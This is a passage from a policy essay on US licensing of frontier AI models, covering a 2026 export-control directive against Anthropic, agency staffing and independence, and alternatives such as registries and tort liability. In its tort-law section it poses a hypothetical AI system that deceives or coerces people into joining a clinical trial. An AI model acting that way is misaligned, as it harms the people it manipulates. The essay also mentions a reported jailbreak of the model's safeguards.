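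Some observers suspected other motives. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* a theory that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company. Others saw the directive as a continuation of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company tried to limit military uses of its models. Froman thinks the true cause may never come out.

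### How export law might reach a model

The government did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reconstructs the likely argument. He teaches law at the University of Minnesota and once worked on national security at the Justice Department. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the detailed regulations.
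2. Those regulations cover "technology" as well as physical goods. Technology includes information that somebody needs to develop or use a controlled item.
3. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's foreign staff.
4. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. It had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.
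5. If letting a foreigner use Fable 5 exports controlled technology, Anthropic needs a licence to do so. It had none, so it had to cut off its foreign users.

Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face but doubts the fifth step. He considers three things the government might say Anthropic was exporting.

The weights fit the regulations best, since they are the technology itself. But customers who use Fable never receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them, perhaps including the people best able to fix the safeguards.

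The second candidate is the model's output. Instructions for a cyberattack might count as information needed to use a controlled hacking tool. That would justify blocking those instructions, but not, by itself, stopping a Canadian from using Fable to plan a holiday. To defend a complete ban, the government would have to claim that Fable's safeguards were so weak that any foreign user might obtain dangerous output, which Anthropic denied.

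The last possibility is that any remote use of the model is an export. Export rules have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use software running on American servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to some remote use, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, similarly argues that export law assumes a thing moves from one country to another, whereas a hosted model stays where it is and people abroad use its abilities. Reddie, who runs a security research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, also notes that a control on certain model weights from the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations in June, although BIS was not enforcing it.

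Smith suggested in 2024 that the Commerce Department might issue AI licences, partly because it had experience with export controls. But Smith was discussing a regime with published requirements, and Commerce had no such regime when it wrote to Anthropic.

### Release by request

The government relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. As Reddie quotes the letter, "a license will no longer be required" to export the model to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Officials had therefore already used the language of licensing for access to a model.

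Fable 5 returned around 1 July, 19 days after the directive. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, reports that its new safeguards passed questions to weaker models more often.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release.

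Anthropic had already released Fable 5 when the government stepped in, so the directive worked like a stop order. OpenAI's case is closer to de facto licensing, because the company delayed releasing GPT-5.6 without any reported order to do so. The Center for American Progress thinks the treatment of Anthropic served as an implicit threat to other developers. This is fairly likely, though OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway.

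Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the review process and its scope were still unclear in late July, as the 60 days were running out. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Without the text, the public can't tell how a developer could refuse to take part or what would happen if it refused.

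The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, may matter for the next dispute. It restricts supplies of advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It does not decide whether using a model is an export. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes removes the dormant control on model weights.

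However, BIS used to say that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a significant exception to that guidance. The law firm adds that BIS had itself supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The government now seems more willing to assume it can control remote access without a new statute. A court need not agree, because *Loper Bright* ended automatic deference to the agency's view, and judges still consider, among other factors, whether an agency has interpreted its powers consistently over time.

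### Three objections from three directions

Critics with quite different politics objected to how the administration used its power. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same White House, favours regulating large developers as companies. In *What Should Be Done*, a June post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. The post opens by saying that it does not give OpenAI's views, which matters because OpenAI's model was one of those held back.

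Ball predicted that the government would refuse every request for a general release until it had a safety standard. He was wrong. Within about two weeks, before it had finished the framework, the government had allowed the release or re-release of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The approvals still broadly fit his complaint, because no published standard explained them either.

Ball also said that each week of delay is expensive, because a developer recovers much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. He added that if only about 100 approved companies can use the best models, there may be too few customers to pay for the data centres now under construction. He nevertheless thinks the administration was right to worry about catastrophic risks, and he blames its overreaction partly on advisers who had spent the previous year dismissing those risks.

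The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is more concerned about presidential power. It warns that under secret rules, the White House could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. The White House could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. The Center offers no evidence that either has happened. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It wants Congress to attach conditions to that power, including mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

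In a piece for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes an "FDA for AI", Juan Londoño argues that the White House's improvised approach might be worse because it gives officials a way to punish companies they dislike. They can threaten an export control, or label a company a risk to the military's supply chain, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic earlier in the year. Londoño concedes that the FDA, despite its faults, has to give technical reasons, provides due process and some predictability, and is subject to oversight by Congress.

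Londoño goes further than the evidence when he says the Fable case has shown that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic says it did test Fable with the government before launch, and Londoño mentions this himself. If Anthropic's account is right, the case suggests instead that cooperating with the tests gave a company little protection.

Some evidence supports the suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no apparent plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive. Still, Anthropic might struggle to prove in court that officials had unlawfully singled it out, because the government could cite the reported jailbreak as a rational basis for acting, even if some officials were glad of the result.

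### De Mooy's five questions

Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release. She asks whether the review is a process that developers can predict or a power that officials can use as they please. Her test is whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

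| Question | What De Mooy would require | What happened between June and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Published categories of dangerous ability and a published standard of evidence | A classified process, with the decision left to the director of the NSA |
| How long can the review last? | A maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power | Up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with trusted partners, but no stated limit on the wait for general release |
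| Who gets early access? | Published criteria | About 100 organisations, with no published criteria |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | Written reasons, a way out of the restriction and an appeal to another authority | Private talks between Anthropic and the White House |
| What does the public learn? | Yearly statistics, and prompt notice of any restriction with the reason for it | A secret framework |

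Much of this would be possible without revealing military secrets. De Mooy points out that the government has for decades published how strong an encryption product or how fast a chip must be for export rules to apply, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She would let officials keep their hacking tests secret but have them publish a rough measure, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

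De Mooy's second requirement would let a developer release its model if the deadline passed without a decision, as American drug firms once could. This would reverse the default of a true licence. The deadline would satisfy the courts' demand for prompt decisions and stop officials from blocking a model by ignoring it. But an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through because it ran out of time. A supporter of licensing could reject this requirement and keep the other four.

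### Would a statute have prevented this?

The June episode supports Sexton's point that the government already has a veto over releases without a licensing statute. But the directive was cruder than a licensing law would need to be. It applied to foreigners because export law is about foreigners, and it also shut out Americans because Anthropic couldn't separate the two groups. An agency with power over deployment could have ordered Anthropic to disable certain hacking functions for everyone.

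But the episode is weak evidence of how a statutory regime would behave. Ball, Londoño and De Mooy object mostly to the lack of standards, reasons and appeals, which a well-drafted statute would supply. The directive also hit a company that was already fighting the administration in court, so it may reflect that dispute more than how officials treat developers in general. And because the evidence is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the blocked model was dangerous. Critics therefore can't use the case to show that regulators block too much, nor can supporters use it to show that they catch real dangers.

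A licensing statute would not necessarily prevent a repeat of the June restrictions. The same president who oversaw them could appoint the head of a licensing agency. The Export Control Reform Act already gives officials wide discretion on national security grounds, and Congress could easily write another statute like it. Mark and Scher, who want an agency fast enough to keep up with AI, would exempt it from public comment and White House review and let it suspend a licence before a hearing if the danger was imminent. An official with those powers could send a letter very like the one Anthropic received. To prevent that, the statute would have to require written reasons from the official and give the developer a hearing before a judge within days.

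## Who should issue licences, and how independent must they be?

Written reasons and prompt hearings require staff, and the US government has few people who can evaluate a frontier model. A licensing office would have to write standards, test models or check the developer's own tests, decide each application by a deadline, inspect developers after release, and defend its refusals on appeal.

Guha and colleagues think compliance with a licensing law would depend largely on the government's capacity to approve and revoke licences. They doubt that it could hire, train and keep enough technical staff. They add that the single new agency usually proposed would lack the expertise of existing regulators, which already oversee most high-risk uses of AI. If a developer wanted to sell a frontier model to hospitals, for instance, the new agency might repeat work the FDA already does, or approve the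 model without knowing much about hospitals.

The FDA's experience also shows how fast the number of applications can grow. It approved its first AI-enabled medical device in 1995, then approved 64 in 2018 and 221 in 2023. Guha and colleagues doubt that a licensing law could limit applications by covering only frontier models, because small models keep catching up with large ones. The expiring licences that Mark and Scher recommend would add renewals to the regulator's workload.

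### A rough staffing estimate

The staffing assumptions in the table below are invented for illustration, including the assumption that ten people spend three months on each application. The costs follow a method that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used in May 2026 to estimate a budget for CAISI. The method allows about $350,000 a year for each staff member, including overheads such as benefits, and adds 10% for other costs. It then adds 18% of that total for outside contracts and computing.

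| Task | Assumption | Staff for 20 applications a year | Staff for 60 applications a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing standards and building tests | The same team, however many apply | 25 | 25 |
| Reviewing applications | Ten people for three months each | 50 | 150 |
| Inspecting developers | Three people for every four applications | 15 | 45 |
| Appeals and other legal work | One person for every two applications | 10 | 30 |
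| Support | One person for every eight others | 13 | 31 |
| Total staff | | 113 | 281 |
| Yearly cost | | $51 million | $128 million |

The result depends mostly on whether the agency tests models itself or checks the developer's tests. If three people could check an application in a month, 20 applications would need five reviewers instead of 50. That would be much cheaper, but the agency would rely on the developer for most of its evidence.

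A short deadline makes the agency harder to staff. Each application in the table takes 30 person-months of work, so finishing one in 30 days would require 30 people working at once. Fifty reviewers could handle the applications if they arrived evenly through the year, but if four developers applied in the same month, the agency would need 120. It could reduce these peaks by starting work during training, as Salvador proposes, or by borrowing experts from other agencies.

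*Certified Safe* compares an AI regulator with the FDA and concludes that it would hardly need as large a budget. The FDA's 2024 budget included $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products, which covered around 30,000 products and 40,000 facilities. Salvador is surely right about the total, but the FDA's average is about $153,000 a product, compared with about $2.5 million for each application in the paper's illustration. Nearly every frontier model that an agency reviewed would be new, unlike most medicines on the market, which are old and familiar.

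Bank supervision, which Carpenter and Ezell compare with AI regulation, is even harder to use as a guide to staffing. A count of examiners leaves out the banks' own compliance staff, who do much of the work, and it covers thousands of banks, most of them much simpler to understand than a frontier developer. An AI agency might need fewer officials in total than the bank regulators have, but far more per company.

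### What CAISI has to work with

CAISI is the obvious first candidate to issue licences, since it already tests models for the government. According to the Institute for Progress, its $15 million budget for 2026 consists of up to $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. A third of the budget is temporary. The president asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, in a request prepared before the release of Mythos.

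The Institute for Progress estimates that basic tests and standards would cost $26 million a year. It puts the cost of all the work the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI at $84 million, including $24.6 million to develop tests and standards and $13.7 million to monitor the field and run the tests. The Institute assumes that many tests won't need major updates for years, which looks optimistic given how quickly tests become outdated as models improve.

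None of the $84 million is for licensing. Under the Action Plan, CAISI doesn't have to inspect developers, decide applications or defend its decisions in court. If Congress added those duties, the total for 20 applications would be between $84 million and $135 million on the illustration's figures, depending on how much the new work overlapped with CAISI's other work. The $100 million that Sexton requests could be enough for a few applications a year, but probably not for 60.

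CAISI has had worse problems in 2026 than its budget. Dean Ball reported in June on Hyperdimensional that the government hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI, and that senior officials fired him within days. The remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared and could not communicate with other agencies. Ball has joined OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), and his account of the stop-work order is second-hand. But if it is right, more money would not have helped, because the government was not using the experts it already had.

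Sexton adds that the officials who acted in June on the report about Fable 5 had not taken part in the model's earlier safety evaluations. A larger CAISI could have checked the report quickly, but only if someone had asked it to. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to let CAISI advise senior officials directly, which might help. CAISI also has no statute of its own, so a new administration can change its mission or close it.

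Pay is another obstacle. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood put the top salary on the ordinary federal scale at $195,200, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000. Bonuses can raise a federal employee's total pay to $250,600, and the government can exceed that for a few critical posts. New recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, who wrote for a think tank aligned with the administration, also blame diversity programmes for deterring experts, but they offer little evidence for this.

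They suggest a reserve of experts who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. That could work well for an agency that wants help using AI, but it would be a poor way to staff a licensing office, because reviewers might be judging their own employer's model or a rival's. The government's new Tech Force, which places technologists in agencies for one or two years, looks more promising. It received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month for about 1,000 places, so low pay evidently doesn't deter everyone. But a reviewer who leaves after a year may be looking for a job at a developer while still deciding that developer's application.

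Britain has a larger group of testers than the United States but has not given them a veto. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described the institute's mission as minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says that CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. He puts this at around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends, but does not say over what period. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of total government spending. That comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because a test does not cost more when a larger government runs it. In absolute terms, the Institute for Progress considers its own figure of $84 million about level with the budgets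 of similar organisations.

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants Britain to turn the institute into an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards. The regulator would still be under a government department, so it would be more independent of AI companies than of ministers.

### Independence from the president

An agency is independent of industry if companies cannot steer its decisions, and waiting periods and disclosure rules can help prevent that. It is independent of politicians if the president cannot tell it what to do about a particular model. Some measures strengthen one kind of independence but weaken the other. *Certified Safe* suggests charging developers fees like those that provide part of the FDA's budget. Politicians would find it harder to underfund an agency with its own income, but the agency would depend on the companies' money. Rasser prefers funding from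 Congress, which protects the agency from the companies but leaves it exposed to the kind of neglect CAISI has suffered.

If the president controls the agency, he might also have it block a company he dislikes or approve a dangerous model from a company he favours. A safeguard against unfair refusals may not prevent unsafe approvals.

The simplest licensing body is an office within a government department. Sexton points out that CAISI is already in the Commerce Department, alongside the bureau that handles export controls, and could get classified information more easily than a private auditor. But such an office is vulnerable to pressure from the White House. According to Rasser, the Commerce Secretary can dismiss the head of CAISI, and the president can dismiss the Secretary. A president who wanted a particular decision could therefore get it by replacing one or two people.

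Congress traditionally dealt with this problem by creating a commission. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, has five members who serve seven-year terms, and by law the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025, President Trump fired its two Democratic members because their service did not fit his administration's priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

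The Supreme Court largely ended this arrangement on 29 June 2026, during the dispute over Anthropic's models, with its ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The Court held, six to three, that the limit on removing FTC members was unconstitutional, and overruled the 1935 decision that had allowed such limits. The majority reasoned that because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, the president must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, "When an agency 'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power."

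A commission that licensed AI models would almost certainly fall under this rule, because it would write binding regulations and decide whether private companies could release their products. The Court found that the FTC exercised executive power when it did similar things.

The majority also doubted that these commissions had ever been independent of politics, arguing that protecting an agency from the president often makes it more obedient to Congress. It added that when one person is in charge, voters know whom to blame. A supporter of licensing might accept this last point, since a president who had to answer for every dangerous release might be more careful. But voters cannot judge decisions that the government keeps secret, and they may learn too late that an approval was a mistake.

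The Court left open two questions that could affect the design of a licensing agency. It did not decide whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court from removal, so a similar tribunal for licensing appeals might be possible. It also said that purely "investigative and informative" powers need not be executive. Congress might therefore be able to set up a protected body that tests models and reports its findings, while someone else decides whether to block a release. The president could ignore the report but could not fire anyone for writing it. It is less certain that such a body could force developers to hand over their models, because that would mean enforcing the law against private companies.

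On the same day, the Court voted five to four to uphold removal protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). That exception rests on the history of America's early national banks. A new AI regulator would have no such history. The dissenting justices in *Slaughter* asked why monetary policy alone should be exempt.

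### What is left of the commission model

Congress can still create a commission with fixed terms, but the president can probably end any member's term early. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests other ways to limit presidential influence. Congress could require the Senate to confirm more of an agency's officials, set procedures the agency must follow before acting, or require a minimum number of members to be present. It could also require more than a bare majority of votes, so that at least one member from the minority party would have to agree.

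Some of these ideas could stop a licensing agency from granting licences. Suppose a five-member commission needs four votes to grant a licence, and the president fires the two members from the other party. The remaining three can't approve anything, so every new model stays off the market until the Senate confirms replacements. The same rule at the FTC would mostly have left companies free to carry on. The Congressional Research Service notes that such rules could make an agency slow or unable to act, and that would be especially harmful at a licensing agency.

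Congress could instead require four votes to refuse a licence. That would protect a developer from a hostile president, but any two members could then force the approval of a dangerous model. A commission that could not get four votes for refusal would have to approve every application. The choice depends on whether lawmakers fear wrongful refusals or wrongful approvals more.

Requiring a court order as the final step would give companies more protection from a president who wants to punish them out of spite, because the government would have to persuade a federal judge, whom the president can't fire. Anthropic's draft bill takes this approach. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the government could act if a model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have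 to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control.

But judges would still depend on a technical agency for evidence. If the White House controlled that agency, it could withhold the evidence and the case would never reach a judge. Judges would also do little about wrongful approvals. A developer whose model is blocked has a strong reason to sue, but when the agency approves a model from a developer it favours, there may be nobody with the right to sue.

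The bills pending in Congress mostly leave the decision with the president's cabinet. The FRONTIER Act gives it to the Commerce Secretary, and the AI Kill Switch Act gives it to the Department of Homeland Security. Anthropic has pitched its draft legislation to lawmakers, but none is reported to have introduced it.

### Rasser's review agency

Martijn Rasser works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation, and was previously an executive at two AI start-ups. In July 2026 he proposed a statutory agency with CAISI as its technical core. The agency would review each frontier model for up to 30 days before release, have outside experts check the results, and publish written findings. He wants Congress to create the agency and its emergency powers together. He thinks that if the evaluator has no legal power, the government will resort to unsuitable tools such as export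 controls, and that if there is no evaluator, it will issue orders based on unchecked claims.

If a credible report of a serious danger arrived after release, the agency would have 72 hours to check it. It could then impose a temporary order, which would need independent validation and a full written decision within 30 days. Rasser answers the objection that 72 hours is too short by saying the agency would be checking one specific claim against tests it had already run. That answer is reasonable for a reported jailbreak, but much less so for a danger the earlier tests missed.

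The agency would have several options besides banning a model:

- If someone found a narrow jailbreak, the developer might have to fix it and monitor use.
- If a model gave moderate help to people who wanted to misuse it, the developer might have to limit access and keep better logs.
- If a model had a highly dangerous ability and users could get around its safeguards, the agency could restrict it temporarily until the developer improved them.
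- If a model posed an acute threat to national security, the agency could issue an emergency order and begin a classified review.

Rasser calls the review before release a mandatory gate, but he puts the burden of proof on the government throughout. A developer would have to wait for the review but would not have to prove that its model was safe, and a restriction would lapse if the agency missed its deadline or could not validate the danger. As under the drug law of 1938, the developer could go ahead if the agency did not act in time, so the staffing problem would threaten safety more than it would threaten developers.

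Rasser answers critics who expect companies to capture a statutory agency by arguing that the process behind the 12 June directive already fits the definition of capture. Amazon, which he describes as a competitor of Anthropic's, privately warned a cabinet secretary before the directive was issued. Officials then made their decision in private, with no independent check or public record. Rasser says any risk from a statutory agency is "strictly less" than the risk from a system that depends on which executives have personal access to which secretaries.

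His reply works well against people who think that without an agency there would be nothing to capture, but "strictly less" is too strong. The June directive was a rare intervention against one company. A licensing agency would make decisions about every leading developer, year after year, so companies would have more reason to build lasting influence over it. An executive who lost at the agency could also still phone the secretary, unless Congress limited the use of export controls.

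Rasser's protections against capture include rules on conflicts of interest, several competing outside evaluators, reviews by Congress's auditors, and an expiry date that would force Congress to reconsider the agency. Most of these would survive *Slaughter*, but his fixed, staggered terms for the agency's leaders probably would not give them much security. His proposal doesn't mention the ruling, though he published it more than three weeks afterward. If the president can fire the leaders anyway, the agency's integrity has to depend mainly on the written findings and court review.

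### Build the agency first?

Critics of CAISI say it is too politicised and too small to regulate anyone. Rasser agrees that this is true now, but sees it as a reason to pass a statute giving CAISI protected funding and a firmer mandate. Guha and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from similar facts. They want policymakers to consider whether the government can carry out a rule before adopting it.

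Rasser has good reason to want a better agency whatever Congress decides about licences. The government has already shown that it will block a model when it is worried enough, and it needs people who can tell a serious report from a minor one. The same staff would be useful for incident reporting or for protecting power companies from hackers. CAISI already has some experience to build on, having carried out more than 40 evaluations, and it has agreements to test models from five major developers before release.

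An agency's mistakes do more harm when it has a binding veto. If 30 people run a voluntary testing programme and fall behind, the public gets fewer reports. If the same 30 people issue licences and fall behind, they must either keep safe models off the market or approve models they haven't properly examined. They may be tempted to approve them, since delays anger powerful companies immediately, while a missed danger might never cause an accident.

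A statute also cannot guarantee the agency's funding. Congress could authorise $100 million a year and later appropriate only $15 million, and developers would still have to apply for licences. Justice Gorsuch raised a related problem in *Slaughter*. If Congress regrets giving an agency so much power, it may need a veto-proof majority to take it back, because few presidents will sign away power they control. A licensing law that Congress passed while trusting one president would therefore be hard to repeal under the next.

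Supporters can reply that an agency may never become capable if it has to wait for its powers. Developers can withhold information from a voluntary tester, and Congress has had little reason to fund an office whose advice the rest of the government can ignore. Experts may also be more willing to accept a lower salary if their work leads to binding decisions. These points are plausible, but the British institute's experience suggests that a government can build a capable group of testers without giving it a veto, at least while companies choose to cooperate.

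Congress could fund the agency at once but delay the licensing requirement until the agency had completed a set number of trial reviews on time. Developers would have to take part in the trials but could release their models whatever the result. The trials would replace the invented figures in the staffing table with real ones and show how often the agency's findings differed from the developers'. But a very dangerous model might appear during the trial period. The government would then need a narrow emergency power like the one Rasser proposes. Without one, it would probably use export controls again.

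## What do opponents of licensing propose instead?

Most critics of licensing still want the government to act on frontier models. They propose that it gather information, make developers pay for harm, protect the likely victims, or let private bodies supervise developers.

To compare the proposals, suppose a company releases a powerful model in March after failing to detect in its own tests that the model can write a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine. A criminal uses the model to write one, and in June the worm shuts down computers at 40 hospitals and costs them $50 million. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a similar case. A deployment licence would have prevented the attack only if the licensing agency had found the ability that the company missed.

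### A national registry

Two months after Altman asked the Senate for licences, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a registry as a lighter first step. Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Developers of models around or slightly above GPT-4's level would have to tell the government, in confidence, about each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, without handing over the weights or the data itself. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

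*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Hadfield co-wrote, adds the developer's test results and a description of its security to the registry. Developers would register a model before deployment and check the entry twice a year. Those that didn't comply would pay a fine set as a percentage of annual turnover.

In the hospital case, the developer would have filed an entry before March, but it wouldn't have mentioned worms because the developer didn't know about them. In June, officials would at least have known whom to call, what the developer had tested for, and which other models of similar size and design to check.

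A supporter of licensing can reply that a complete entry would have left the government just as powerless. A developer could write "can produce computer worms" on the form and still release the model the next day.

A registry with a ban on unregistered models is close to a licence, though. Hadfield and colleagues would let the government remove a model from the registry for inadequate or deceptive disclosure, which would make the model illegal to use. If Congress also allowed removal on safety grounds, registration would work much like a revocable licence. Hadfield and colleagues call registration a "foundational step" wherever policymakers want fuller licensing, for example for models that manage the power grid. McKernon and colleagues say that a registry should contain no licensing requirements or mandatory standards.

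### Reports of harm

The 2023 Stanford HAI brief, which Cuéllar also co-wrote, favors adverse-event reporting over a registry. Such reporting could let the government learn about risks without drastically increasing its capacity.

Medicine already uses incident reporting. McKernon and colleagues describe FDA databases in which manufacturers, health professionals and consumers report what product they used, what went wrong and what happened to the patient. Several similar reports can prompt officials to investigate, even though a single report proves little.

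If the first hospital had reported the worm within hours, officials might have been able to warn some of the others. They might also have noticed smaller attacks in April and May. But someone has to suffer harm before anyone can report it, and for a fast worm or a pathogen, the first report may come too late.

It is also harder to trace harm to a model than to a drug. A patient usually knows which pill she took, but a hospital attacked by a computer worm can't see which model helped to write it. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. The developer is often best placed to discover the link, because it can search its own records for the criminal's requests. But it also has the most to lose from reporting what it finds, since a court might later use the report against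 it.

### Making developers pay

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to control AI risk mainly through lawsuits rather than a licensing agency. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) points out that a developer earns the revenue from a risky model while other people bear much of the risk. Making the developer pay for the harm would give it a reason to reduce the risk by whatever method was cheapest.

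Weil favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, the more usual rule, it pays only if it was careless. He thinks negligence would encourage developers to adopt well-established precautions and then stop, which is not enough when nobody yet knows how to make very capable models safe. Under strict liability, a developer would also gain from finding new precautions. A jury would also know more than a licensing agency, because it would be judging a model that had already failed in a particular way.

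Under strict liability, the hospitals in the hospital case would not have to prove that the developer's tests were careless, but they would still have to show that the model contributed to the worm. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that under existing law, a developer could plausibly be liable if it failed to evaluate its model carefully or add reasonable safeguards. However, some courts might refuse to hold it responsible for a criminal's actions, as some have refused to do with gun makers.

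Liability works badly when the harm is larger than the company's assets. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion releases a model with a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm to society is $2 billion. But the developer can't lose more than $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million, a twentieth of the expected harm. It would have no financial reason to spend $500 million on a safeguard that removed the danger.

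Weil's solution is to charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe, even if it never happens. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into joining it. The drug harms 100 participants, and each is owed $100,000 in compensation. The jury finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so it adds $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant. The same finding in the hospital case would raise the developer's bill from $50 million to $2.05 billion.

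Weil acknowledges that this depends on near misses being common. If only one in ten such releases led to a near miss that reached a court, the developer in the earlier example would expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages, not $2 billion. A court could multiply the award by ten to compensate, but a $20 billion award would bankrupt many companies, which would bring back the original problem.

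The law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to make them many times larger than the compensation. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times larger. He thinks state courts could make the change themselves, though he would prefer legislators to make the rules clear in advance.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or raise enough money from investors to cover itself, would not be allowed to deploy its model. Weil calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. An insurer could keep a model off the market by refusing to cover it, just as an agency could. Unlike an official, the insurer would have its own money at stake, but only up to the limit of the policy,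 so it would have little reason to worry about a catastrophe's losses above that limit.

Van der Merwe and colleagues, who include the 2023 white paper's lead author, see liability as a useful addition to regulation but not a replacement, and they would choose regulation if they had to pick one. They argue that lawsuits can take years and most end in a settlement, so courts would be slow to establish what AI developers are liable for. Weil replies that legislation could set the rules quickly, and that a regulator has to estimate the same risks as a jury, but earlier and with less evidence.

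Ketan Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's co-authors, has since given a more damaging reply in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that liability can discourage developers from investigating or disclosing their models' dangers, much as he and Ball had warned that a capability trigger would. After an accident, a developer that expected the hospitals' lawsuits to ruin it might also rush out a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

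Legislators could reduce these problems, for instance by imposing extra damages on developers that hadn't looked for the harm, or by making directors personally liable after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough. He wants government officials or independent experts to have the legal power to make developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt. This power needn't involve licensing, since an inspector can have a right to see the tests without a right to block the release.

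He also thinks strict liability would treat some useful models unfairly. A model that can find software flaws may help hospitals fix more of them than it helps criminals exploit, but its developer would pay for the attacks and get no credit for those the model prevented. Weil would reward such benefits with subsidies instead of excusing the harm. He accepts that liability has gaps and that governments may need to regulate open-weight releases directly.

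### Rules on use, and better defences

Other critics would regulate how people use models rather than the models themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who don't share this view, summarise the argument for it as being that it protects innovation by letting developers experiment without licences or many technical standards.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor combine this approach with investment in society's defences. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades because people and organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They also think a model's safety depends largely on the context in which it is used. A model that writes a persuasive email often has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so filtering emails on receipt may be a better defence than restricting the model. They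 want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and they oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

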